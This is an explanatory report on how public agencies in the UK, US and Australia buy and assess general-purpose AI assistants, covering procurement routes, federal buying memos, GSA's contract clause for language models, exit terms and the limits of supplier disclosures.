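# How public agencies buy and assess general-purpose AI tools

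## General-purpose AI tools and how they reach public agencies

Public agencies in many countries now give their staff general-purpose AI tools. These are commercial products, such as Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT, that will attempt almost any task a person can describe in words. Until recently, an agency that wanted AI usually bought or built a system for one job, such as matching faces or estimating an offender's risk of reoffending. Many of the rules for assessing AI in government were developed with those single-purpose systems in mind.

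A housing officer in a local authority might use one of these products to turn the transcript of a team meeting into notes, to shorten a tenant's nine-page complaint to a paragraph for the manager who will answer it, and to find out which rules apply to a homeless applicant whose case she has to decide. She uses one product under one licence for all three tasks, but the mistakes it might make differ a great deal. Colleagues who were in the meeting can correct the notes. The tenant will probably never see the summary of the complaint, and if it leaves out the mould in a child's bedroom, the manager may not find out. A hallucination, meaning a false statement that a model presents as fact, could end up in the decision about the applicant's home. Each of the three tasks is a separate *use*, which means one task for which staff employ a tool, in one working process.

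### Models, assistants and narrow tools

A *general-purpose model* is an AI model, usually a large language model, that is not trained for any single task and that people direct with written instructions. An *assistant* is a commercial product, such as Copilot or ChatGPT, that is built on a general-purpose model and that staff use for many tasks. A *narrow tool* is an AI system built and measured for one defined task.

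Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, explain why the way engineers build a narrow tool matters to whoever later assesses it. The engineers first define the task, then collect examples with the right answers attached and train the system to match those answers more closely. This gives them an error rate, which they can break down by ethnicity, sex or age. The work is also slow and expensive, so few such tools reach service and auditors have some chance of keeping up. With a general-purpose model, a new application requires only a written prompt. The housing officer created three uses in a day without asking anyone to build anything.

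A supplier can also build the same general-purpose model into a product with a single advertised purpose. It writes fixed instructions for the model (to turn a consultation into a clinical letter, say), adds a form and sells the result as a letter-writing product. Relins and Birks follow the EU's AI Act in separating the model from the system around it, and they argue that the model's open-ended output, learned bias and fluent but unreliable explanations carry over into every product built on it, including bespoke ones that look narrow. They seem right, although a buyer who knows the product's one task can at least compare a sample of letters with the recordings they were based on.

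These products have become common, as in England's health service. In January 2026, NHS England's *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (2026) announced a self-certified registry of 19 suppliers whose tools record conversations between clinicians and patients and produce transcripts and summaries. The term "notetaking" describes only the tool's job, so a hospital has to ask what kind of model writes the summary.

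### How a tool arrives

Whether anyone assesses an AI assistant before staff start using it depends a good deal on how it reached the agency. A tender is the route most likely to prompt an assessment, because the agency has to write down what it wants, bidders have to respond, and security and data protection staff normally see the papers before anyone signs. Even then, the agency may describe the assistant's purpose in terms as broad as "productivity", which gives an assessor little to assess it against.

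Ordering under an existing framework is quicker because a central body has already agreed suppliers, prices and terms. A UK minister told Parliament in a written answer that the government holds contracts with resellers of Microsoft products, including Copilot, and that departments typically judge value for money through their own internal governance (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2025). According to a second answer, the Department of Health and Social Care spent £4.3 million on Microsoft licences in the year to January 2026, at prices the Crown Commercial Service had negotiated nationally (Parallel Parliament, *Department of Health and Social Care*, 2026). The central body checks the supplier without knowing how a department's staff will use the product. The department usually needs a business case to place an order, which gives it an opportunity to carry out an assessment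 but does not guarantee that it will.

When a supplier adds an AI feature to software that an agency already licenses, the agency may not have to buy anything, and the only formal decision may be an administrator's choice to leave a setting on. Markson's *Copilot trial* describes two versions of Microsoft 365 Copilot at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions. The paid version works inside Word, Excel and the other Office applications and can access the organisation's own data. The free version has been open to all the department's staff since April 2025. The Scottish Government also makes Copilot Chat available to everyone who works for it and prefers it for general purposes, according to its *Use of large language models and ChatGPT in the public sector* (2026).

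Existing licences also influence which product an agency chooses. According to ACS's *Government defends Microsoft AI Copilot deal*, Chris Fechner of Australia's Digital Transformation Agency defended choosing Copilot for a government trial by saying that the public service already held around 180,000 licences for the Microsoft software that Copilot extends. In May 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an investigation into Microsoft's business software, including Copilot, and invited evidence on whether bundling, default settings and poor interoperability limit customers' choices. By October, according to the CMA's *Microsoft’s business software ecosystem* (2026), it had proposed to designate Microsoft as having "strategic market status", which would make interventions possible.

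In the United States, nearly free offers have been decisive in bringing these tools into federal agencies. The General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's central buying agency, negotiates discounts for all agencies at once through its OneGov programme. Under one deal, agencies paid $1 each for ChatGPT until the end of September 2026, then paid for what they used at half price, with no platform fee or minimum spend (Will, 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*). OpenAI also waived a licence fee of $15 per user per month. Anthropic followed in October with 40% off Claude and no minimum purchase (FedScoop, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). A one-dollar price is too small to prompt the scrutiny that spending normally attracts. By the time agencies pay more, staff have had a year to build the tool into their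 work, so an assessor who then finds a problem has to argue for withdrawing the tool.

Even a low-priced federal system needs an "authority to operate", a formal security approval that can take months. To help with this, GSA offers a shared platform, USAi, which it launched free of charge in August 2025 and began to charge for in September 2026. According to FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?* (2026), GSA handles the acquisition and testing so that agency teams "can just rapidly turn the key". However, GSA's testers cannot know which tasks a particular caseworker will give the tools.

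General-purpose AI tools also reach agencies through pilots. Agencies tend to assess pilots lightly because they are small and temporary, which becomes a problem if nobody reassesses the tool when a pilot grows or becomes permanent. Australia ran a six-month trial of Copilot in the first half of 2024 to test whether government could use it safely and responsibly, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Artificial intelligence in the public sector*. About 7,500 people took part, at a 15% discount, and many agencies then kept the product. The UK ran a similar trial with 20,000 civil servants in 12 organisations in late 2024, according to UK Parliament's *AI in Government* (2025). Both governments set out to evaluate the results. Smaller trials are harder to track. iTnews' *Fed gov pays to access at least six AI suites* found Australian agencies with five, eight or nine licences for Claude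 or Gemini, which presumably cost less than the A$10,000 at which agencies must report a contract. Australia's Parliamentary Budget Office contained its experiment by running Claude and a Google subscription off the office network, on devices with no access to the office's data.

Finally, staff use public chatbots without asking the agency. Relins and Birks, citing earlier survey research, attribute the uptake of general-purpose AI in public services as much to practitioners acting on their own as to official rollouts. The agency does not assess this use because it does not know about it. Its only protection is a generic use policy, meaning general rules that apply to all staff use of AI without an assessment of each use.

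Legal duties vary much less than the routes by which agencies get AI tools. European and UK law requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before high-risk processing of personal data, whatever the software costs. The extra safeguards that US federal policy requires for "high-impact" AI likewise depend on what the AI does. The route mostly affects whether anyone notices that a duty has arisen. With a tender or an order, someone whose job is to ask about these duties receives a document to review, but no such document arrives when a new AI button appears in Word.

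### The scale of adoption

Australia has the closest thing to a full count of AI subscriptions in government. After Senate hearings, Senator Jane Hume asked departments and agencies the same question about their AI subscriptions, and in August 2026 iTnews added up the answers from the 67 federal entities that had replied. They held about 29,000 paid Copilot licences, including over 7,000 at the Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade and over 5,000 at the health department. The true total is higher because there are 1,386 entities, although the 67 include some of the largest. The count excludes the free Copilot Chat as far as iTnews could separate it. Agencies that did not name the product hold at least 2,000 more licences. Much of this information is missing from the AI transparency statements that the same entities must publish.

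The largest UK figure is for a planned rollout of Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 NHS clinicians and support staff, described in NHS England's *500,000 NHS staff to get new artificial intelligence tools*. The rollout is expected by October 2026 and follows a trial with more than 30,000 people in 90 organisations. Each NHS trust receives licences according to its headcount, typically starting at around 2,000. NHS England expects doctors to use Copilot to draft letters, ward clerks to build rotas and manage beds, and managers to write board papers, so a single purchase covers work with very different consequences for patients. The tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), bought 32,000 licences and planned to reach 50,000 during 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *HMRC rolls out Microsoft Copilot AI*. HMRC staff must complete 90 minutes of training before they receive a licence.

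American figures are larger and measure different things. By September 2026, 1.7 million of the Defense Department's 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, its platform for commercial AI models, and roughly half a million of them used generative AI almost every day. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) attributes those numbers to an official speaking at a conference, who said there were about 80,000 users when the second Trump administration began. A day later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported the higher count in its title, citing the Pentagon's top AI officer. The two totals conflict, since one week's users cannot outnumber everyone who has ever used the platform. One is probably older or counts something other than people, but either would be a large increase from 80,000. Across government as a whole, OpenAI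 said in September that over 1 million employees had access to ChatGPT, and it expected its new deal to extend access to about 23 million people in federal, state, local and tribal government.

The numbers of licences, people with access and people who log in are all different, and none of them measures how often people use a tool. A department can know exactly how many Copilot licences it holds without knowing how many of its decisions rely on a Copilot summary.

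### Stages and responsibilities

Agencies adopt general-purpose AI tools in stages, though they often skip some or take them out of order. Job titles differ between countries, and in a small agency one person may hold several of the roles below.

| Stage | What the agency does | Who usually leads |
|---|---|---|
| Buying | Chooses a product and a route, and agrees terms | Buyer |
| Checking the supplier | Examines security, data handling and the supplier's test results | Security officer and data protection officer |
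| Classifying uses | Lists the tasks staff give the tool and sorts them by the harm an error could do | AI lead, with each service owner |
| Testing | Tries the tool on real work and measures its errors, including those that staff miss | Service owner, with the AI lead |
| Publishing | Discloses what is in use and for what | AI lead |
| Reviewing | Looks again after incidents, model updates and new uses | Service owner |

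The buyer is the procurement officer who runs the purchase. The security officer decides whether the product may connect to the agency's systems. The data protection officer advises on the DPIA, but the agency is legally responsible for carrying it out. The AI lead, whose American counterpart is the chief AI officer, sets policy across the organisation. The service owner runs the process that uses the output. In the housing example, this is the head of complaints for the tenant's summary and the head of homelessness services for the applicant's case.

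Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, recommends that agencies write down who is responsible for what, from the model's developer through to legal oversight and audit, because a public body cannot pass its responsibility to a vendor. Where responsibilities stay diffuse, Xavier expects agencies to swing "between underuse and uncontrolled experimentation". The proposal draws on existing literature and Xavier has not tested it in an agency, but it suits the way agencies get AI assistants. A narrow tool has an obvious owner in the service that asked for it, while an assistant comes from the IT department, and the head of complaints may not have asked for it or know that the team uses it. The Scottish Government, replying to a freedom of information request, described its own use of generative AI as "generally considered an operational matter" and held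 no record of ministers advising any public body on the subject.

Two kinds of check recur throughout these stages. An *assurance process* is the sequence of checks an agency uses to decide, based on evidence, whether a system is fit to go into service and remains fit afterwards. It should end with a named person deciding whether to approve the system, refuse it or attach conditions.

A *task-specific risk assessment* examines one use of a tool: its purpose, likely errors, the people it affects and the safeguards around it. If a manager uses a tool to summarise tenants' complaints, the assessor would ask how often the tool omits something important, whether the manager still reads the original complaints, and how a tenant could find out and object.

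The housing officer's employer can check the supplier's security once for all three of her tasks. But it would need a separate risk assessment for each task, and another when she thinks of a new one. The argument that such assessments cannot keep up with a general-purpose tool is based on this need to repeat them.

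## Procurement routes and contract terms

A public agency buying an AI assistant has to decide whether to invite competing bids, choose a procurement route, settle the terms and, ideally before signing, work out how it could leave the supplier. Its bargaining power tends to shrink as the purchase proceeds. Before the agency signs, the supplier has a reason to accept independent testing or a ban on training with the agency's data. Once several thousand staff use the tool every day, the supplier can refuse such requests with little risk.

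### Whether to compete

In most of the UK, the Procurement Act 2023 makes competitive tendering the normal way to award a contract above a set value (Scotland has its own rules). Public bodies can lawfully avoid a full tender by ordering through a framework or by making a direct award.

A central body sets up a *framework* by running one competition to choose the suppliers. Some frameworks require a short further competition among those suppliers when another public body places an order. Others let the buyer order directly from one supplier, as long as the framework sets out how to choose. On G-Cloud, the government's framework for cloud software, a buyer searches a catalogue, compares the entries with its written requirements and orders from the best match without asking for bids.

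A *direct award* outside a framework gives a contract to one supplier without competition. The Act allows this only on listed grounds, such as extreme urgency, a supplier's exclusive rights, or the need to buy more from an existing supplier because a different product would be incompatible with what the public body already has. The body must normally publish a notice explaining its reason first. The compatibility ground fits office software well, since a department that keeps its documents, email and access permissions in Microsoft 365 can argue that no rival works inside them as Copilot does. This may be true, but the argument depends on an earlier purchase that the department probably made without AI in mind.

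The Good Law Project, a legal campaign group, reported in November 2026 that UK public bodies had made over 280 AI deals, worth more than £500 million, without competition. The average is about £1.8 million a deal, though a few large contracts could account for most of the money. The total suggests that many buyers never had rival bids to compare, but it does not show that anyone broke the law, since framework orders and direct awards can both be legal. In a tender, several suppliers answer the same questions about accuracy and data handling, which makes weak answers easier to spot. A buyer with only one supplier can ask the same questions but has less to compare the answers with.

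Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed employees of seven US cities for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024) and found that AI tools often reached the cities outside the conventional procurement process. Some cost too little to need a tender, while others came free or as new features in software the city already had. A city that asks its questions about AI only in tender documents will not ask them about these tools. Interviews in seven cities cannot establish what share of purchases bypass tendering, but AI assistants have reached national governments by the same routes.

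US federal agencies can also make large purchases without competing bids. In October 2026, FedScoop was still reporting questions about a sole-source (noncompetitive) contract that the Department of Health and Human Services had awarded to Anthropic.

### Buying on price

The OneGov programme makes it even easier to skip a comparison, because GSA has already negotiated the price and buyers need a reason to look elsewhere. Anthropic at first charged $1 per user for Claude for Government and extended that price to the end of October 2026. In late October Google was offering Gemini for $0.47 per agency until 15 November, and nobody had announced what would follow. GSA said it would renew expiring agreements "where appropriate". The programme is also expanding beyond the largest companies. Konkel (2026) reported in *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business* that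 (US)AI, a Maryland firm separate from GSA's similarly named USAi platform, was offering discounts on licences and pilots until September 2028.

Under the new OpenAI and Anthropic agreements, agencies pay per token, the small unit of text by which suppliers meter use, instead of per person. A department with 1,000 users at $15 each per month used to know that it would spend $15,000 a month, but now its bill depends on how those people use the tool. FedScoop reported that the analyst firm Gartner finds such costs hard to predict because suppliers give little insight into how they count and bill tokens. Tracy Woo of Forrester, another analyst firm, warned that a small group of heavy users can account for a disproportionate share of the cost. Metered bills may help assessors somewhat, since they can show which teams rely on the tool most, though not what they use it for.

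These discounts partly conflict with the government's own advice on competition. Its main AI buying memo, discussed next, lets agencies give credit to suppliers that avoid bulk pricing, minimum spends and exclusive discounts where these encourage spending with one company. The new OpenAI and Anthropic deals follow part of that advice because they have no minimum purchase, but they are still discounts for the whole government at once.

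### What the federal buying memo requires

*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), which officials usually call M-25-22, set the rules that most US federal agencies follow when they buy AI. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending and management.

The memo covers AI systems and services that agencies acquire or that others acquire for them. It excludes the intelligence agencies, national security systems, most AI bought for research, and AI that a contractor happens to use while doing other work. It applies to contracts from solicitations issued at least 180 days after 3 April 2025, or from the end of September 2025. It also applies to older contracts, including long-running licences, when an agency uses an option to extend them after that date.

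Planning starts with a team from several parts of the agency, such as procurement, security, privacy, civil rights and legal staff. The team lists the likely risks and the "reasonably foreseeable" uses of the system, then makes a first judgement about whether any use will be high-impact, meaning that decisions about matters such as rights or safety would rest mainly on the AI's output. The list is short for a face-matching system, but staff will think of most uses for an assistant after the purchase. Agencies must draw up the list in every case, though they have to make the first judgement only "to the greatest extent practicable". The memo does not set how detailed the list must be, so a hurried team could list only meeting minutes, emails and translation.

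During market research, agencies should look beyond their current suppliers and ask for demonstrations in conditions close to those staff will work in. The memo strongly encourages them to buy by results, stating the outcome they need and how they will measure it. A council buying a tool to summarise complaints could set a limit on the share of summaries that omit something important. A department buying an assistant would first have to choose some tasks to measure.

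When an agency invites bids, it should disclose, where practicable, whether it plans a high-impact use or thinks one is reasonably likely during the contract. It must also tell suppliers what information they will need to provide for such uses. If an assistant is available to a whole department, a high-impact use at some point seems likely enough that buyers would do well to ask for this information even if they have not planned one. Before choosing a supplier, agencies must test the products on offer as far as practicable.

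The contract then has to cover several subjects:

| Subject | What the contract must provide |
|---|---|
| Use of data | A permanent ban on training publicly or commercially available AI with the agency's non-public inputs and outputs, unless the agency explicitly consents |
| Ownership | A clear division of intellectual property rights between government and supplier |
| Privacy | Terms that meet federal privacy law and policy |
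| Lock-in | Protection against prohibitive switching costs, such as data portability, knowledge transfer and transparent prices |
| High-impact uses | Compliance with the federal safeguards for those uses |
| Monitoring | The agency's right to evaluate performance and risk regularly, for example every quarter |

The monitoring terms are the most demanding. For an independent evaluation, the agency must use data that it has defined itself and that closely resembles the data in real use. The memo's guidance adds that the supplier should not have access to this data, since it could then tune the product to the test. The supplier must give the agency enough access and time to run the tests, or the agency may let the supplier run them under close observation. A contract may not stop an agency from disclosing the results internally, but the memo does not protect publication, so a supplier could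 still try to keep poor results from the public.

The memo's wording is weaker on changes made to an assistant after purchase. Agencies are "encouraged" to require a supplier to meet performance standards before it releases a new version, or to return to the old version if the new one fails. They should "consider" requiring notice before a supplier adds new AI features. These terms matter more for an assistant than for a narrow tool that stays the same for years, because the supplier may replace the assistant's underlying model several times during one contract, and results from the original tests may no longer hold after the first replacement.

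### Whether Copilot counts as an AI purchase

M-25-22 excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, "such as a word processor or map navigation system". To decide whether a product qualifies, an agency considers whether it is widely available to the public and has substantial purposes other than AI. Under the memo's examples, an ordinary word processor that suggests text and corrects spelling would probably be exempt, but word-processing software that people use mainly for its AI would probably be covered.

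The paid Microsoft 365 Copilot falls somewhere between those examples. Anyone can buy it, which favours an exemption. But an agency that orders Copilot licences separately is paying almost entirely for AI, so the memo should apply. The agency reaches the opposite answer if it treats Copilot as a feature of Word and Excel, which people used long before Copilot existed. The first reading is more convincing for a separate order, because the AI is the reason for the purchase.

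The free Copilot Chat is harder to classify. An agency that gets it with an office suite has bought a widely available product with many non-AI functions, so the whole suite, including the chatbot, could qualify for the exemption. Yet staff can use the chatbot for much the same work as an assistant the agency bought separately. A supplier could therefore take the same AI functions outside the memo's scope by moving them from an add-on into the basic suite.

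Timing widens the gap because the memo applies to new contracts and extensions. If a chatbot is added halfway through a contract, the memo's requirements may not apply to it until the next renewal. The provision on notice of new features could help, but only if the agency chose to include it, and an agency that considered its office suite exempt had no reason to.

### Political neutrality as a buying condition

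In July 2025 an executive order required federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles". The first is truth-seeking, meaning a model should answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. The second is ideological neutrality, meaning developers should not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless a user asks for them or can readily see them. Contracts must include these principles, and a supplier that breaks them and does not correct the problem may have to pay for taking the model out of service.

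OMB's memo M-26-04, issued in December 2025, turned the order into instructions for buyers. Agencies must obtain at least four things from a supplier:

- its acceptable use policy, which lists what customers may not do with the product
- a model, system or data card, which is a summary of how the developer built and tested the model and where it performs poorly
- guidance for the people who will use it
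- a way for those people to report outputs that breach the principles

Agencies can ask for more information where they need it, including details of training, evaluation results, controls built into the product and changes made by other companies. They had until March 2026 to update their procedures.

Much of this paperwork would be useful whatever one thinks of the order's politics. An acceptable use policy, for example, lets a buyer check before signing whether its planned uses are allowed. The neutrality principle itself is hard to write into an enforceable contract. A supplier can promise to run a particular test and share the results, but a general-purpose model answers an unlimited range of questions, and people disagree about which answers are neutral. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, called the requirement technically and contractually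 unworkable when she welcomed GSA's decision to remove most of that language from its own contract clause, according to *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026).

### GSA's contract clause

GSA's clause for large language models makes many of these aims standard contract terms. GSA issued it in late September 2026 as a *class deviation*, a change to its buying rules that serves as policy until the agency withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use the clause immediately and had to use it from 19 October. They may add it to existing contracts. According to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, GSA planned to include the clause in a November update to the Multiple Award Schedule, its catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts.

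The clause treats office software quite differently than M-25-22 does. It applies when the government buys a chatbot, an assistant, an agent or an "LLM-enabled document or productivity tool", if the language model is a material feature and handles government data. Copilot in an office suite fits that description whether or not the agency pays extra for it. The clause does not apply if the agency neither requires nor accesses the AI features and does not process government data with them. A buyer who plans to leave Copilot off should therefore consider what will happen when an administrator turns it on.

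The June draft, by contrast, exempted AI embedded in common commercial products, as the law firm PilieroMazza (2026) explained. GSA's first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), released in March, was broader than either later version. It would have applied to every GSA solicitation and contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities", not just those involving language models.

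After industry objected, the June draft added several protections for suppliers. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) listed an exception for trade secrets, a cap on the cost of decommissioning, and written notice with a chance to fix the problem before termination for cause. The final text changed the balance again, in both directions:

| Subject | June draft | Final clause |
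|---|---|---|
| AI that contractors use internally | Could fall within the clause | Outside it, unless the government accesses the tool or the contracting officer decides otherwise |
| Office and productivity software | Exempt if AI was embedded in a common commercial product | Expressly covered |
| Suspension by the government | Until the supplier resolved performance problems | At any time |
| Subcontractors | Duties depended on their role | Duties apply if they handle government data |
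| Political content | "Unbiased AI principles" and a ban on built-in partisan judgements | Reasonable efforts to make the model accurate and objective, with most of the earlier wording gone |

Will (2026) reported most of these changes in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. She also found that GSA had capped decommissioning costs at 25% of the affected order.

The clause overrides conflicting commercial terms, including those a user accepts by clicking a button. This is valuable for an AI assistant because online terms can change during a contract, and the person clicking may have no authority to agree to them. A contractor must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours.

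Protection for government data extends to "government usage context", meaning records that are created by the government's use of the model and that reveal how the government works. For example, if tax investigators spent a month asking an assistant about one industry's accounting methods, their questions could together reveal an unannounced inquiry, even if no single question contained anything secret. A clause that protected only uploaded files would not cover those questions.

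GSA also gives agencies the right to test what they have bought. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, a commentary for private buyers, explains that the government may run automated benchmarks on the system as configured by the supplier for government users, and that the contractor must make its best efforts to provide the tools. An assistant's behaviour depends on its instructions, filters and connections to documents as well as on the underlying model, so a good result from the developer's public test service may be weak evidence of how the version an agency's staff use will perform.

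The contractor has seven calendar days to report any change to the model that makes its outputs materially less truthful or materially weakens its safeguards. As Zava points out, the seven days run from when the contractor identifies the change, so staff may already have been relying on worse answers for some time. For agents, the clause also requires a record of intermediate steps and retrieved sources, to the extent that the system records them. Under the clause, such a record is "not a faithful explanation of the model’s internal reasoning".

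### Who should carry the obligations

Suppliers' main complaint about the June draft was that it placed duties on companies that could not carry them out. Palantir, whose platforms can run other companies' models, called it "fundamentally flawed and irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for models it does not control, and urged GSA to withdraw the rule (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Nvidia raised the same problem for developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public. Anyone can download and run such a model without dealing with its publisher, which may never see government data and cannot accept obligations in a contract it does not know about. The Professional Services Council (PSC, 2026), which represents government contractors, also called the duties for open-weight developers unworkable, although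 it welcomed a narrower licence for the government and better protection for suppliers' intellectual property.

GSA accepted part of this argument when it tied subcontractors' duties to the handling of government data. It also no longer requires contractors to pass down foreign-control requirements for fully open models, whose developers publish their code and training data as well as their weights. This exception does not cover models with only public weights. The main contractor remains responsible for implementing the clause and must use its best efforts to vet its subcontractors.

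An agency that buys Copilot from a reseller has a contract with the reseller, which cannot retrain the model or decide when Microsoft replaces it. But if the reseller had no responsibility either, the agency could find that nobody it has a contract with owes it anything when the model changes. Requiring the reseller to obtain commitments from the companies that supply it seems more workable, even if some of them then look for government contracts outside GSA, as companies warned they might during the consultation.

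Civil liberties groups were more concerned about political pressure. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology considered the final version a significant improvement but thought an administration could still read "accuracy" and "objectivity" broadly to push a political agenda. The government keeps the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supported testing for bias but told Will she did not know what that phrase meant. Contractors must still provide documents and testing methods related to the "unbiased AI principles" on request.

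The new right to suspend a model at any time makes their concern more serious. An agency needs to be able to stop using an unsafe tool quickly, without first arguing over whether its performance has fallen. But officials could also use this right to punish a supplier because they dislike its model's answers, and the supplier would struggle to prove that this was the reason.

### A dispute over permitted uses

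Agencies and suppliers can also disagree about how a model may be used, even when it works well. In early 2026 the Defense Department sought the right to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic wanted to keep restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The president then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Defense Department treated the company as a supply-chain risk. GSA released its first draft clause soon after this dispute, which Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) called the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic".

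The case for the government's position is that elected officials and the law should decide how the military uses what it buys, and that no commander should have to consult a supplier's policy during an operation. On the other side, the developer may know better than the buyer where its model is unreliable, and the law may not yet address a use that AI has only recently made possible. The disagreement is more likely with a general-purpose model because it can attempt almost anything, so the company selling it has to set limits by listing uses. A company selling software to schedule aircraft repairs has little reason to mention surveillance.

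In late October 2026, Anthropic was still in a legal battle with the Pentagon, but civilian agencies could buy Claude at GSA's new discount, and FedScoop described the company's relations elsewhere in government as apparently solid. The episode shows that a civilian agency can lose access to a supplier for reasons unrelated to its own contract. The order to stop using Claude would have applied even to a benefits agency that used it to summarise letters and had no part in the dispute over autonomous weapons.

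The GSA clause does not clearly settle such disputes. It overrides commercial terms that conflict with it, but a supplier's ban on a particular use might not conflict with anything in the clause. It is safer for agencies to compare the supplier's acceptable use policy, which M-26-04 requires them to obtain, with the list of intended uses and to negotiate any exception before signing.

### How to leave

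M-25-22 encourages agencies to decide in advance what would make them stop using a tool, such as a rise in cost or a fall in performance. An agency may also want to leave because the supplier retires the model. Once an agency has decided not to extend a contract, it should work with the supplier on the format of its data, the date access will end and a plan for transferring anything it has a right to keep.

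When an agency switches to a different AI assistant, its documents are usually easy to move because it can keep them in its own systems. However, some of the saved prompts, custom agents and software connections that staff have built up will not work with another company's product. An agency can ask bidders to show how they would export each of these before staff create any, since it may otherwise not learn how difficult switching is until it has a reason to switch.

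When a contract ends, the GSA clause requires the supplier to delete government data securely and permanently, including "fine-tuned model weights, embeddings, indexes, and caches", and to document the deletion in writing. Embeddings are numerical representations of text that help a system find relevant documents. A supplier that deleted only the original files could leave behind an index that still reveals something about their contents. Zava recommends that agencies ask for the format of the deletion record before signing and check that it covers all these items.

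When a supplier replaces a model, agencies face a change similar to leaving the supplier, but smaller. Under the GSA clause, the contractor must use reasonable efforts to let the agency try the new model while the old one is still running, for at least 30 calendar days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. If another company controls the retirement date, the contractor only has to pass on that company's notice within five business days and make its best efforts to provide the new model when it becomes available. Anthropic, for example, gave developers 61 days' notice when it announced on 30 September 2026 that it would retire one version of Claude on 30 November.

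Whether 30 days is enough depends on how many uses an agency has to check. A tester who needs two working days for each use could cover about ten in that time. A hospital trust with a letter-writing tool and a few other established uses might be able to check them all. A department that has given an assistant to 20,000 people would have to choose which uses to retest. To do that, it needs to know what those people use the assistant for.

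## Checking the supplier's evidence, security and data protection

Before an agency knows how staff will use an AI assistant, it can read the supplier's account of the product, find out who has reviewed its security, and trace what happens to the personal data that staff type in. For the housing officer's employer, these checks could settle whether staff may enter a tenant's complaint into the assistant at all, but they cannot show whether the assistant's summary will mention the mould in the child's bedroom.

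### What suppliers disclose

*Supplier evidence* is whatever a vendor provides about its product, such as model cards, test results, certificates and answers to questionnaires. M-26-04 requires US federal agencies to collect some of it, but a supplier can hand over every required document and still reveal very little. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines how much useful information vendors give when American local governments ask for it.

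The AI FactSheet is a form with 23 open questions about a product's purpose, training data, performance and governance. It comes from the GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 public bodies that keeps a searchable registry of completed forms. A vendor has to complete one to join. The coalition mainly checks that the vendor has answered every question, and leaves each government to judge the answers.

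Two of the researchers independently scored 39 completed forms from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive information), then settled their disagreements. The team also interviewed nine people who worked for vendors and ten who worked for public bodies.

Vendors did best at describing what their tools were for, and 16 of the 39 forms earned the top score on that subject. Twenty-two forms got the lowest score on training data. One vendor described its dataset only as "collected with proprietary methods", and another mentioned "tens of thousands of images" without saying what they were.

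The forms were no better on performance. In 21 forms the vendor reported no results, although 18 of those named a measure, such as accuracy, that the vendor could have reported. Other vendors gave a figure without enough detail to interpret it, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". None of the reported evaluations used publicly available test data. One vendor, asked about performance, claimed a 70 to 90 percent cut in the time it takes to write a report. That figure belongs in a business case, but it doesn't measure whether the reports are accurate.

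The interviews help explain these gaps. Some vendors saw the form as advertising, since a registry entry may be the first thing a potential customer reads about them. They also worried that competitors would use public records laws to obtain whatever they wrote, and one said of its methods, "that's our edge". Others did not have the information. For example, a small company that builds a product on OpenAI's model cannot describe the model's training data because it has never seen it.

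The findings may not apply fully to the largest suppliers. Eight of the nine vendor interviewees worked for organisations with 50 people or fewer, while Microsoft and OpenAI have the staff to write long technical documents and know how they built their products. The forms were also voluntary and largely public, so a vendor might reveal more in confidence to a buyer about to sign a contract. The scores measure how much a vendor disclosed, so a high score doesn't show that its product works well.

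### What to ask for beyond a model card

A model card covers only the underlying model, so the buyer also needs results for the product as the buyer's staff will use it. Kuehnert and colleagues judged performance claims by whether the vendor identified both the test data and the measure, which is a sensible minimum for buyers too.

Suppose a supplier says that its assistant answers housing questions with 90% accuracy. If the supplier tested it on 200 questions, the assistant got 20 wrong. The buyer should find out who wrote the questions, what counted as a right answer, and which version of the product the supplier tested. The buyer should also find out what the 20 mistakes were, because two invented rules about who qualifies for a home would matter much more than 20 clumsy sentences.

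A buyer could reasonably ask for the following as well:

- the tasks and conditions in which the supplier knows the product does badly
- the name of every other company whose model or servers the product depends on, and what each has promised the supplier
- the exact scope of any security certificate, including whether it covers the AI features
- a chance to run the agency's own tests before signing
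- the names of other public bodies that use the product and will talk about it

Kuehnert and colleagues found that agencies often rely on ISO standards and on SOC 2 reports, in which an auditor examines how a company controls security and related matters. Both can be good evidence that a supplier is well run, but agencies had no comparable certificate for a model's behaviour, bias or suitability for a particular service.

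Kuehnert and colleagues advise local governments to treat a completed form as the start of a conversation. For example, when one vendor wrote that it managed bias through "a mandatory human review process", an agency could have asked who did the reviewing and what they looked for. A public-sector interviewee thought one vendor had answered openly because it felt safe in the relationship and "knew it wasn't a 'gotcha'". This seems plausible, but goodwill can disappear in a dispute, so an agency should also put its right to information and testing in the contract. The researchers also recommend combining documents with independent audits, pilots and system tests, and suggest that governments share their experience of suppliers.

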